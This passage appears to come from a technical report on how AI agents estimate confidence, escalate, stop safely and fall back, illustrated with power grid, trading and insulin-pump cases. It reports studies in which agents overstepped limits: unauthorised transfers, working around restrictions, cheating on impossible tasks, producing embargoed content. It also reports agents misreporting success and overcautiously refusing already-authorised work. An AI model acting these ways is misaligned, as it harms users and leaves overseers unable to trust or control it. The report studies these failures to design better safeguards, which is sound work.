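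Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to calculate the expected cost from the accuracy figure and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the correct choice in 98 to 100 percent of cases, even on the film dataset, which was left out of the training. Without the accuracy figure, the model invented one, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and did the arithmetic correctly from there. Its score fell to about 84 percent overall and to between 48 and 68 percent at a cost ratio of 4, where the decision is most sensitive to the figure. The training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to judge its own accuracy. A grid agent facing a contradictory reading also lacks an accuracy figure, unless the operator can supply one from records of similar decisions.

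Models may also be less cautious when doing a task than when judging a proposed action. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models short office scenarios, such as deleting files or changing a calendar. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 percent of cases when judging a proposed action, but in 4.2 percent when doing the same tasks with tools. All ten models asked less often when acting. The two set-ups differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the experiment cannot identify the cause. But the result is a good reason to test escalation with the agent's real tools instead of asking the model what it would do.

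The same study supports putting the rule in writing. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models Pochampally tested scored between 97 and 100 percent. An instruction such as "escalate any command that disconnects a line" would leave the agent less to judge than a request to escalate when unsure. The wording of the agent's question also matters. After a plain yes, the agent went ahead in 117 of 120 cases when it had asked only for permission, but just a third of the time when it had asked about timing, because a yes did not answer that question.

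### Confidence over many steps

An agent's task usually takes many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes confidence in each step from confidence in the result. An agent has step-level calibration if, among steps it rates at 90 percent, 90 percent are right. It has trajectory-level calibration if, among runs it rates at 90 percent at a given checkpoint, 90 percent succeed. Good step estimates do not guarantee a good estimate for the whole run. If each of twenty steps is 98 percent likely to be right and errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. The chance of success may be higher if the agent can notice and repair mistakes, or lower if one mistake causes others.

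Researchers have tested agents' confidence estimates mostly on software repair, where automated tests show whether the agent succeeded. They often report two measures. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate across groups of similar estimates. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Escalation needs both a low calibration error and a high AUROC. For example, an agent that succeeds on 60 percent of its tasks and reports 60 percent confidence every time has no calibration error, but its reports are no help in choosing which tasks to escalate.

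*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 repair tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every tool call. The models were overconfident even though they were told that accurate estimates mattered more than success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less so. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

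In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a failure. The models' decisions to accept or decline were close to rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so most models accepted too many contracts at first. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures and earned much more by the end, mainly because they declined more work. When the costs are explicit, models seem to err more in estimating their chances of success than in deciding whether to act on those estimates.

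*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger gaps on 100 harder repair tasks. A second copy of each model reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct. The last column below shows how the average gap, treated as a constant bias, would affect a threshold of 75 percent.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Effective threshold |
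|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 41% |

Subtracting the bias would not be enough to fix these estimates. A statistical correction reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but such a correction cannot improve the ranking, which had an AUROC of only 0.58. The corrected agent would give nearly every task a chance of around 35 percent, so at a cost ratio of 4 it would escalate almost everything. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs worked better for Claude Opus 4.5. It reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 and raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, although with so few tasks the AUROC gain could be chance. This review also cost about twice as much.

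Estimates made partway through a run were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, but it fell by nearly the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. An operator who used that drop as a trigger to intervene would have interrupted both kinds of run.

Agents that search the web for answers show a similar pattern. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. At the end of a task, the models' stated confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tested, including confidence, exceeded 0.60, and the models reported 77 percent confidence while only 31 percent of runs succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents often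 abandoning one line of search for another, which makes early confidence in the first line irrelevant.

Confidence estimates made halfway through a task were better when actions had lasting effects. On command-line tasks, where each command can change files, three of the models reached midpoint AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. An agent that switches power lines resembles these tasks more than web research, so its early estimates may be somewhat more informative. For research tasks, Li and colleagues sensibly recommend waiting until the end and restarting if confidence is low. An agent that has already disconnected a line cannot start over, so it needs a reliable estimate before each action that would be hard to reverse.

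### Training better estimates

One remedy is to have a separate model, rather than the agent, estimate the chance of success. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a small model to do this using confidence signals from an agent's whole run. On eight benchmarks, its estimates were better calibrated than those of existing methods and better at separating successes from failures.

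Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained the agent itself, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the final outcome. The agent attempted simulated household tasks several times each and stated a confidence c at every step. Once an attempt had ended, the training rewarded each of those statements by

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This reward favours honest estimates. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward changes with c at a rate of 2(p − c), so it is highest when c equals p. For example, an agent with a 30 percent chance of success can expect a reward of 0.79 if it states 30 percent, but only 0.43 if it states 90.

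Across four versions of this training, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that improvement came from learning that success was rare, since the agent solved only about 20 percent of its tasks. The AUROC over the first three steps is better evidence of foresight, and it improved less, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. For a larger model with 14 billion parameters, it rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be chance. The training did not reduce the agent's success rate. It mostly taught the agent to recognise hard tasks sooner, and on the household tasks it did not clearly improve the agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an estimate would therefore help an operator decide which jobs to give the agent, but would be much less useful for deciding when to interrupt one.

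Both of Hathidara's models are small by current standards, but larger or newer models are not reliably better at estimating their own abilities. On single-step programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but not among GPT or Llama models. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. It predicted success on 62 percent and settled about 10 percent. Letting the model pick its own problems probably widened the gap, because it would tend to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so an operator who deploys one of these models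 cannot take its calibration or its escalation threshold from published results.

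## Whether agents stop in time

An agent can judge its own confidence well and still stop too late. The escalation threshold compares acting with asking at a single moment, but the reason to stop may appear only several steps later. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The agent can be confident that cancelling is part of the job, so it cancels, searches for a window seat and finds none. The traveller now has no flight. If the agent had searched first, it would have found the problem while the original booking still existed.

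*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models declined tasks only after carrying out the irreversible action, which it calls *post-hoc abstention*. In one payment task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the tool for verifying a transfer was missing, then posted unauthorised transfers of $500. An agent might also notice the problem only after acting. On a power grid, for example, it might disconnect an overloaded line and only then read that the neighbouring line is out for maintenance.

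### The AgentAbstain test

*Abstention* is an agent's explicit decision to withhold an action and say why. AgentAbstain measures it with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change, such as a missing tool or a contradictory record. The agent should complete the ordinary version and refuse or ask for clarification in the changed one. *Paired accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets one version of every pair wrong, so it scores zero. An agent that acted at random with probability r would get both right with probability r × (1 − r), which is never more than 25 percent.

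In 131 of the pairs, the task is to make a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file. For these, a *commit check* searches the log of tool calls for the requested actions, and a language model then judges whether the agent's final reply was a refusal. To pass the changed version, the agent must not take the action and must refuse in its reply. The tasks in the other 132 pairs are only requests for information, so the result depends only on the language model's judgment.

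Liu and colleagues ran 17 models once on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy, 59.5 percent, and 13 of the models scored below 50 percent. The table gives paired accuracy for each of the eight reasons to stop.

| Reason to stop | When it appears | Average of 17 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A necessary detail is missing | Before acting | 51% | 69% | 55% | 61% |
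| The requested action is ambiguous | Before acting | 39% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| The instructions conflict | Before acting | 33% | 64% | 69% | 41% |
| The stakes are high | Before acting | 36% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| No tool can do the job | Before acting | 67% | 97% | 80% | 75% |
| A tool fails | During the task | 56% | 49% | 66% | 76% |
| The evidence conflicts | During the task | 28% | 37% | 40% | 30% |
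| A new risk comes to light | During the task | 55% | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| All eight | | 45.7% | 59.5% | 59.4% | 52.5% |

Each row is based on only 30 to 39 pairs, so a gap of a few points between two models may come from a single task. But none of the 17 models scored above 40 percent on conflicting evidence. In one such task, a file's metadata dated it to 2024 and the official registry dated it to 2025. The suspect substation also involves conflicting evidence, the category these models handled worst.

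Tool failures were easier to recognise than conflicting evidence. Among pairs whose ordinary version they had completed, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped correctly in every tool-failure pair, but in only 38 and 28 percent of conflicting-evidence pairs, respectively. A failed tool usually returns an error, whereas two contradictory records both look normal until the agent compares them.

When the reason to stop appeared during the task, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had already shown it to the agent, so failing to look for the problem was not the main cause. GPT-5.4, for instance, repeated a label that marked a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. Models were also no more careful when a task would change something. They handled the altered version correctly in 58.5 percent of those tasks, compared with 61.8 percent of the tasks that asked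 only for information.

Across the changed versions, agents stopped properly in 59.9 percent of runs and carried on in 19.7 percent. In another 17.8 percent, they took no harmful action but did not say clearly that they had stopped. That could be dangerous on a grid, where the dispatcher might assume the agent had relieved the line. Post-hoc abstention made up the remaining 2.6 percent, though GPT-5.1 did it in about one in ten of the tasks that asked for a change.

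An agent's skill at ordinary tasks is a poor predictor of whether it will stop when it should. Gemini 3 Flash passed 91.7 percent of the ordinary versions but 43.6 percent of the changed ones. Newer Claude and Gemini models stopped more reliably than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 points, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks and stopped less reliably. Nobody appears to have published AgentAbstain scores for models newer than those Liu and colleagues tested in May 2026.

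### Informed abstention

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, blame agents' failure to stop on how developers train and score them. Most benchmarks give credit only for finished tasks. An agent that guesses a missing record number correctly scores as well as one that checked, while an agent that stops to ask may score nothing. They call the resulting incentive to proceed *compliance bias*.

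Their remedy is *informed abstention*, in which the agent blocks its next tool call, names the unmet condition and takes a specific next step. If the call lacks a required detail, the agent asks for it. If it cannot confirm the state of the system, it makes one limited check and hands the matter to a person if the check fails. If a high-impact action lacks approval, it states exactly what it is about to do and asks for approval. For the suspect substation, the agent would compare the line's temperature with the current reading once, then call the dispatcher if the contradiction remained.

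The test used 144 simulated scenarios in personnel administration and IT operations. In 120, something the action required was missing, and in the other 24 the user had supplied it. Seven models worked under three conditions: with no policy, with a written policy in their instructions, and with separate software that checked each tool call before it ran. In the table, the first figure is the share of hazardous actions blocked and the second is the share of authorised tasks completed.

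| Model | No policy | Written policy | Enforced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With the written policy, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 refused almost everything because they kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. Pochampally's written policies worked much better, perhaps because they specified what to do in each case and left less to interpret. The enforced check blocked about 90 percent of hazardous actions regardless of the model. It used fixed rules for missing details and a second language model to judge whether the user had approved the action.

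This test is preliminary. It has 24 authorised tasks, so each one is worth about four percentage points, and all 144 scenarios derive from 24 hand-written originals. The check also requires someone to specify which details each tool needs and which actions require approval. That is manageable for a grid agent with a few dozen switching commands, but much harder for an office agent connected to hundreds of services.

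### Measuring stopping and overstepping together

An agent that doesn't stop may go on to do something its operator never approved. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, argues that researchers should measure the two outcomes in the same runs, because each attempt that ends in a safe stop removes later chances to overstep. Suppose a task is impossible and nothing outside the agent interrupts it. If the agent oversteps with probability e on each attempt and stops with probability g, the chance that it eventually oversteps is

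e / (e + g)

If an agent has a 1 percent chance of overstepping on each attempt (e) and a 1 percent chance of stopping, it will eventually overstep in half of its runs. If its chance of stopping is 9 percent, it will overstep in a tenth of its runs, even though e is the same. A test that records only oversteps therefore cannot distinguish an agent that respects its limits from one that gives up early.

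Bouke reviewed 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 87 recorded effects outside the approved scope or breaches of the task's specification, and 26 counted safe stopping as a separate outcome, but only 20 did both. Seventy-nine did not distinguish running out of attempts from ordinary failure.

Bouke also examined 22 incident reports, and in 13 of them the agent continued when it should have stopped or asked. Developers write such reports because something went wrong, so this proportion is not a failure rate for agents in general. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour by Claude. In most of the cases it describes, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

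Sometimes an agent tries to stop and can't. In one of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the operator had misconfigured the command, and the model tried to give up seven more times. An agent may also cheat less when it has an easy way to get out of a task. Bouke cites a benchmark of impossible coding tasks on which GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time, but only 9 percent once it could flag a task for a person. So an operator should give the agent a stop command and check that it works.

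### Stopping without leaving work half done

Even a well-timed stop can leave a task half finished. Suppose the grid agent has to move customers from the overloaded line to a spare one. If it disconnects the overloaded line first and stops there, the customers lose power. Connecting the spare line first keeps them supplied even if the agent stops between the two steps, provided that the grid can run with both lines connected. Designers can often order the steps so that the service is in an acceptable condition after each one.

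One safeguard is for the agent to finish all searching and verification before its first irreversible action. In the flight example, it finds a new seat, reserves it if the airline allows that, and only then cancels the original booking. Instructing the agent to do this is unlikely to be enough, since agents often ignore warnings they have already read. The software around the agent can block the cancellation until a confirmed replacement is on record. A check can also go out of date, for example if another passenger takes an unreserved seat just after the agent finds it.

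In a **staged commit**, the agent prepares its actions, but other software holds back their outside effects until the whole set passes validation. In *Cordon* (2026), validation covers the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. If validation fails, the software discards the actions. This suits emails and payments, but not tasks in which the agent must see the result of one action before choosing the next. For example, a grid operator who needs to see how power flows change after flipping one switch cannot hold back that action until the plan is complete.

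**Repeatable operations.** An operation is *idempotent* if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. "Set the battery's output to 20 megawatts" is idempotent, but "raise the output by 5 megawatts" is not. When a command times out, the agent cannot tell whether the command failed, succeeded without a reply or is still on its way. If the agent repeats "raise the output by 5 megawatts", the output may rise by 10 megawatts instead of 5.

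*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing and email. When a command had succeeded but its reply was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and caused a duplicate in only 0.5 percent of runs. When the command was still on its way, they caused a duplicate in 56 percent of runs, because the check found nothing and they sent the command again. GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25 percent of these commands and Claude Opus 5.5 duplicated 68 percent. Across all the models and faults, the agent reported success in 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, so operators can't rely on the agent's report to find duplicates.

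Li proves that better reasoning cannot fully solve this problem. A command that never ran looks identical to a delayed one until the delayed one takes effect, so an agent that eventually retries in the first case will also retry in the second if the delay is long enough. Waiting works when the longest possible delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99 percent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84 percent.

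Most duplicates can be prevented with an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the agent attaches to a command. The receiving service carries out only one command with that label. Offering keys for every command cut duplicates from 28 to 4 percent, and none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry, so the surrounding software, rather than the agent, should assign the key.

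A retry can also turn out well by luck. *RetryBench* (2026) therefore counts an unjustified retry as an error even if no duplicate follows.

**Compensating actions.** If an action has already taken effect, a later one may repair the damage, for example by refunding a charge or reconnecting a line. The *saga* pattern from database engineering pairs each step with such a repair in advance and, after a failure, runs the repairs in reverse order. Some agent systems ask the language model to devise the repairs, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model may hallucinate them. A repair can also time out, leaving a second uncertain result. It may also restore the records without undoing what happened, so Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

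The software should keep a record of half-finished work. Before sending each command, it should note what the command is for, its key, how to reverse it and which steps depend on it, then add the result afterwards. It needs to record "unknown" separately from "failed". If a battery command times out, for example, the dispatcher needs to know that it may still take effect, how long that could take and that the next step has not started. *Agent libOS* (2026) records how far each action can be rolled back but leaves the repair to a separately authorised operation.

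Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, tested whether software could use this kind of information to finish interrupted work. Two models resumed tasks after unclear results, with and without a planning program that recommended each next action. The evidence and safety filter were the same in both conditions. The models reached a confirmed, safe completion in 30 of 58 cases with the planner, compared with 9 without it. The planner had a complete list of the ways each command might turn out, which few real operators could supply. When the evidence was not enough to establish what had happened, the system left the result as unknown or handed the case to an operator.

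These remedies are still uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to roll back an action.

None of these remedies can reverse an effect that has left the operator's control, such as a message someone has read, data an outsider has copied, a drug a patient has received or an hour customers spent without power. A bank may recover a mistaken payment, but not reliably once the recipient has withdrawn the money. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions in advance by whether a later action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation in policy for the last group. An action's category can change while the agent works. A hospital can cancel a drug order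 only until a nurse gives the dose, so an agent has to check whether that has happened before it withdraws the order.

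## Choosing what to fall back to

After an agent stops, the conditions it was managing keep changing. The load on a power line rises, share prices move and a patient's blood sugar drifts. Operators therefore have to choose in advance what will replace the agent, and work out how long that fallback will stay safe.

The right fallback depends on the service. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an emergency stop can be dangerous if a robot is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. The robot may first have to put the object down or reach a stable position. Among software agents, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) says that a customer-support assistant may offer a limited answer, while a safety-critical controller may halt. Halting is suitable only if the process is fail-safe, meaning that it stays safe when the controller stops.

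### Six options and how long they last

Operators have six main options, which they can combine.

| Option | Safe when | Stays safe until |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setting | The setting was sound and conditions change slowly | Changing conditions use up the margin |
| Revert to fixed rules | The rules fit present conditions and their sensors work | Conditions move outside what the rules cover |
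| Reduce scope | The fault affects only some functions or inputs | A suspended function becomes urgent |
| Go read-only | Nothing depends on the agent acting soon | The next necessary action falls due |
| Hand over to a person | Someone qualified is present, informed and has time | The workload or fatigue becomes too great |
| Shut down | The process is stable without control | The lack of service starts to cause harm |

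Holding the last setting can look cautious because nothing seems to change, but it may be safe for only a few minutes. A rough estimate of the safe time is

T = (L − x − e) / r

where L is the limit, x the present reading, e the worst plausible error in that reading and r the fastest plausible rate of increase. Suppose a line has a limit of 100 megawatts and carries 85, the reading could be 5 too low, and demand is growing by 20 megawatts an hour. Then T = 10 / 20, or half an hour. The equipment may run out of energy sooner. If the agent's last command told a battery to supply 20 megawatts and the battery has 5 megawatt-hours left, it will be empty in fifteen minutes. The line must then carry an extra 20 megawatts, which would overload it.

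Holding the last command also preserves any mistake in it. A safer design stores the last setting that passed an independent check and returns to it if it still suits the current load.

Fixed rules can run for months, but like the power-flow check, they fail if they rely on the same faulty readings as the agent. Reducing the agent's scope avoids this problem when the operator knows which readings are suspect, because the agent can drop just the functions that need them.

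Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, propose read-only and search-only modes for agents built on language models. In their example, when a hospital agent tries to open the records of patients outside a clinician's care, the software restricts it to summarising charts it may already see and looking up medical guidelines. Their other responses range from slowing individual tool calls to permanently stopping the agent with a kill switch. They also suggest setting targets for stopping, such as blocking unauthorised access within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9 percent of the time. They describe only a plan for validating these proposals. Read-only mode would do little about an agent that gives false information, since people could still act on what it tells them.

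Shutting down an agent takes planning too. Even where the law requires a stop function, the operator has to plan what happens after someone uses it.

### Electricity, trading and hospital care

On the grid, holding a setting gives conventional automatic control time to take over. Voltage regulators work from local measurements. Generators have governors that respond to frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply. A governor with a typical 5 percent *droop* would raise a generator from zero to full output if the frequency fell by 5 percent. On a 50-hertz grid, a fall of 0.1 hertz therefore makes a 100-megawatt generator add 4 megawatts, without any message from the agent.

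These controls can keep voltage and frequency steady for hours if enough generation is in reserve, but they do not relieve an overloaded line. Governors respond to the frequency of the whole grid, and a protective relay would disconnect the line and shift its load onto neighbouring lines. The dispatcher therefore has to relieve the overload while local controls hold voltage and frequency steady. Engineers must also set the regulators to return to preset targets when the agent's messages stop, or the regulators may keep following its last command.

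In trading, the usual first step is to cancel the agent's open orders. This prevents the runaway buying and selling that ruined Knight Capital in 2012, but it leaves the firm with whatever the agent has already bought or sold. Suppose the agent has bought 100,000 shares at $50 and has sold futures to protect 60,000 of them against a fall in price. The other 40,000 shares are unprotected, and a 3 percent fall costs the firm $60,000. The cancelled orders may have included the futures sale that would have protected them.

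A better safe state would cancel orders that add risk, keep those that reduce it, and allow only trades that shrink the remaining position. The software must wait for the exchange to confirm each cancellation before calculating that position, because an order may go through before its cancellation arrives. Selling everything at once would end the exposure, but a large sale can push the price down and turn a possible loss into a certain one. An unprotected position may be tolerable for hours in a quiet market but only seconds in a falling one, so the firm should base its time limit for holding one on the size of the possible loss.

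A pause also moves risk to other people, so one that is safe for a single firm can make the market less safe. If the agent was a market maker, which continually offers to buy and sell, its customers must find someone else to trade with when it withdraws. If an exchange pauses trading in a share, holders cannot sell it and may sell related futures instead. The risk is greatest when many firms withdraw together, as some did in the 2010 Flash Crash.

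A hospital agent that schedules operations can stop in the afternoon with little immediate harm, because the next day's list already exists and staff can make urgent changes by phone. It can safely stay stopped until the list after that is due, unless it stopped after removing a patient from one slot and before assigning another.

A device that controls breathing cannot stop in this way. If a patient on a ventilator stops breathing on their own, the machine typically switches to a preset breathing rate, and if the machine itself fails, staff have to ventilate the patient by hand within minutes. For infusions, the safe state depends on the drug. Stopping an opioid is usually safer than continuing it blindly, because too much can stop a patient's breathing. But stopping a drug that supports blood pressure can make the pressure collapse within minutes, so holding the last rate until a nurse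 arrives is usually safer.

### How often insulin pumps fall back

Choosing a fallback is harder still for an insulin pump. Without insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours, but a pump that holds a high rate can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Automated pumps are not AI agents, but researchers have measured how often these pumps fall back and how their users respond.

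A *hybrid closed-loop* pump automates background insulin, but the user still tells it about meals. In 2017, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G became the first automated insulin system on the market. According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, users had to calibrate its sensor two to four times a day. The pump left automatic mode after problems such as a missed calibration or unreliable sensor readings. It also left automatic mode if blood sugar stayed too high or if insulin delivery stayed at its upper or lower limit for too long.

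Medtronic's design has an intermediate step called Safe Basal, in which the pump delivers insulin at a fixed, cautious rate for a limited time. If the problem remains after that, the pump returns to its programmed rates. The user then has to manage any corrections, but the pump keeps delivering insulin even if the user is asleep.

*10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* reports that the early pump left automatic mode more than once a day when children first started using it. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* and *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* report much lower exit rates for its successor.

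| Pump and users | Exits per person per week |
|---|---|
| Early pump, children, first two weeks | 8.4 |
| Early pump, the same children, third month | 4.2 |
| Successor, adolescents and adults in its main trial | 1.2 |
| Successor, 4,120 people in everyday use | 0.9 |

The groups differ in age and setting, so the new design alone doesn't explain the whole difference in the table. In the successor's trial, for instance, adolescents had 1.6 exits a week and adults had 1.1. But the successor also did better in a trial that compared the two pumps directly. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the successor produced fewer alerts and kept adolescents and young adults in the target glucose range for longer, with a similar amount of time at low blood sugar.

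In the successor's main trial, the pump left automatic mode an average of 1.2 times a week. Safe Basal timeouts caused 0.5 of those exits, because the user had not calibrated the sensor or the sensor had expired. Users switched automatic mode off themselves another 0.3 times a week. About a quarter of all exits happened overnight, when an alarm has to wake someone to take over. The trial recorded no serious harm from the device in over 20,000 days of use, which is good evidence that the pump and its fallback were safe together.

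Frequent exits were still a burden. According to the review *Closed-loop systems*, about a third of adults stopped using the early pump's automatic mode within a year and 30 percent of children did so within six months, mainly because of sensor errors, calibration and too many alarms. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* adds cost, supply problems and discomfort from wearing the device, so mode exits explain only part of why people stopped. It also reports that 31 percent of adults in one diverse group never turned automatic mode on.

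Some people who kept the pump gradually used its automatic mode less. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, average time in automatic mode fell from 78 percent at four weeks to 63 percent at six months, and ten of the 71 children eventually gave it up. By contrast, *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* reports no dropouts and 85.6 percent use after a year. That clinic selected its patients and introduced the pump in stages, starting with a week on the sensor alone, but the study could not show which of these steps helped.

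The successor added an adjustable glucose target and automatic correction doses. Its everyday users still pricked their fingers 3.4 times a day on average, the same rate at which children on the early pump calibrated in their third month. This suggests that the successor's lower exit rate did not come mainly from less fingerstick testing. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports a median of over 80 percent of time in automatic mode across several later systems, including some from other makers. An operator who introduces an agent should count fallbacks per week, because staff may abandon a system that falls back safely but too often.

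### A degradation ladder

Safe Basal and the programmed rates that back it up form a short *degradation ladder*, a fixed sequence of increasingly restricted modes. Each step needs an entry condition, a list of permitted actions, a time limit and an exit. The ladder below is for the grid agent. Its figures are illustrative, and a real operator would calculate them from the network's margins.

| Step | Entry condition | Permitted actions | Time limit | Exit |
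|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reduced scope | One substation fails its balance check twice | Agent regulates voltage and schedules batteries from cross-checked sensors, with no trading or switching | 3 hours | Up after 30 minutes of consistent readings; otherwise down to step 2 |
| 2. Hold | Three missed heartbeats, or step 1 expires | Equipment keeps its last checked settings; agent sends no commands | 15 minutes, or less if load moves quickly | Down to step 3, or up if the dispatcher approves |
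| 3. Local control | Step 2 expires | Regulators and governors use preset targets; agent is read-only | Until the evening peak | Up if the dispatcher approves; down if a line nears its limit |
| 4. Manual operation | Dispatcher takes over, or a line nears its limit | Dispatcher switches lines and sets generators | One shift, then a relief crew | Up after engineers find and fix the fault |
| 5. Planned disconnection | No other action can keep lines within their limits | Dispatcher disconnects customers in a planned order | As short as possible | Reconnect in stages as capacity returns |

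The service doesn't have to go through every step after a fault. If the agent crashes, the service should go straight to step 2, and an imminent overload should go straight to the dispatcher. When a time limit expires, the service should move to a more restricted step, never back to normal, because time passing doesn't mean the fault has gone.

Returning to normal operation should be harder than leaving it, so that the agent doesn't switch rapidly back and forth. Alarms use hysteresis for the same reason. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a robot resume normal work only after the operator has resolved the fault and renewed the robot's authority. It also recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts, because repeated attempts can cause wear and extra work for people. The lower fallback steps also need their own resources. For example, if the grid's local controls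 depend on the batteries, the agent must not drain them during normal trading.

Everyone involved needs to know which fallback step is active. A dispatcher who sees steady voltages might assume the agent is also watching line loads, when it has been read-only for an hour. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* has the surrounding software record the degraded mode so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation.

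### A telescope and a data centre

Two designs apply these ideas to agents that control equipment. *JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that chooses observations for a solar telescope at Ganyu, China. Its fallback ladder responds mainly to the loss of the model. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes a control system for AI data centres that also responds to missing measurements.

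The telescope has four levels of control. At level 0, a remote language model uses reports on clouds, image quality and solar activity to decide what to observe. If three calls in a row to the model fail, each after five seconds, the system drops to level 1. The programs that analyse the images then send plain data summaries, and a smaller model at the site is supposed to make the decisions. If that model fails, the telescope's older rule-based scheduler takes over at level 2. At level 3, people operate the telescope.

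One successful call restores level 0, so recovery is quick, but on a poor connection the system could keep switching back and forth. If half of all calls failed at random, it would fall back after 14 calls on average and return after two more. For a telescope, the result would probably be a few badly chosen observations. A grid agent would need a longer run of successes, and probably a dispatcher's approval, before returning to level 0.

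Cruzes's data-centre design treats each missing measurement according to how much harm a wrong guess could do. For water use, which changes slowly, the software keeps the latest reading but widens its margin of error. For spare power capacity, it assumes a low value so the agents do not commit power that may not exist. If an optical link's alarm status is missing, the software stops optimising until fresh data arrive, because there is no safe substitute and assuming the link is healthy could send traffic over a failing one. The software also labels every estimated value so the agents can avoid decisions that depend on it.

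The same design covers the loss of other components. A simulation normally checks each action before it reaches the equipment. If the simulation is unavailable, the agents may take only a short list of actions that don't increase power use, move computing work or change network routes. If the agents lose contact with the program that coordinates them, each one stays at the last setting that worked for all of them. Cruzes notes that power use in these data centres can change in less than a second, so a freeze would need a strict time limit.

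A grid agent would need both kinds of protection. The suspect substation would not trigger a health monitor like the telescope's, because the language model would still be answering, and better handling of missing data would not help if the model went offline.

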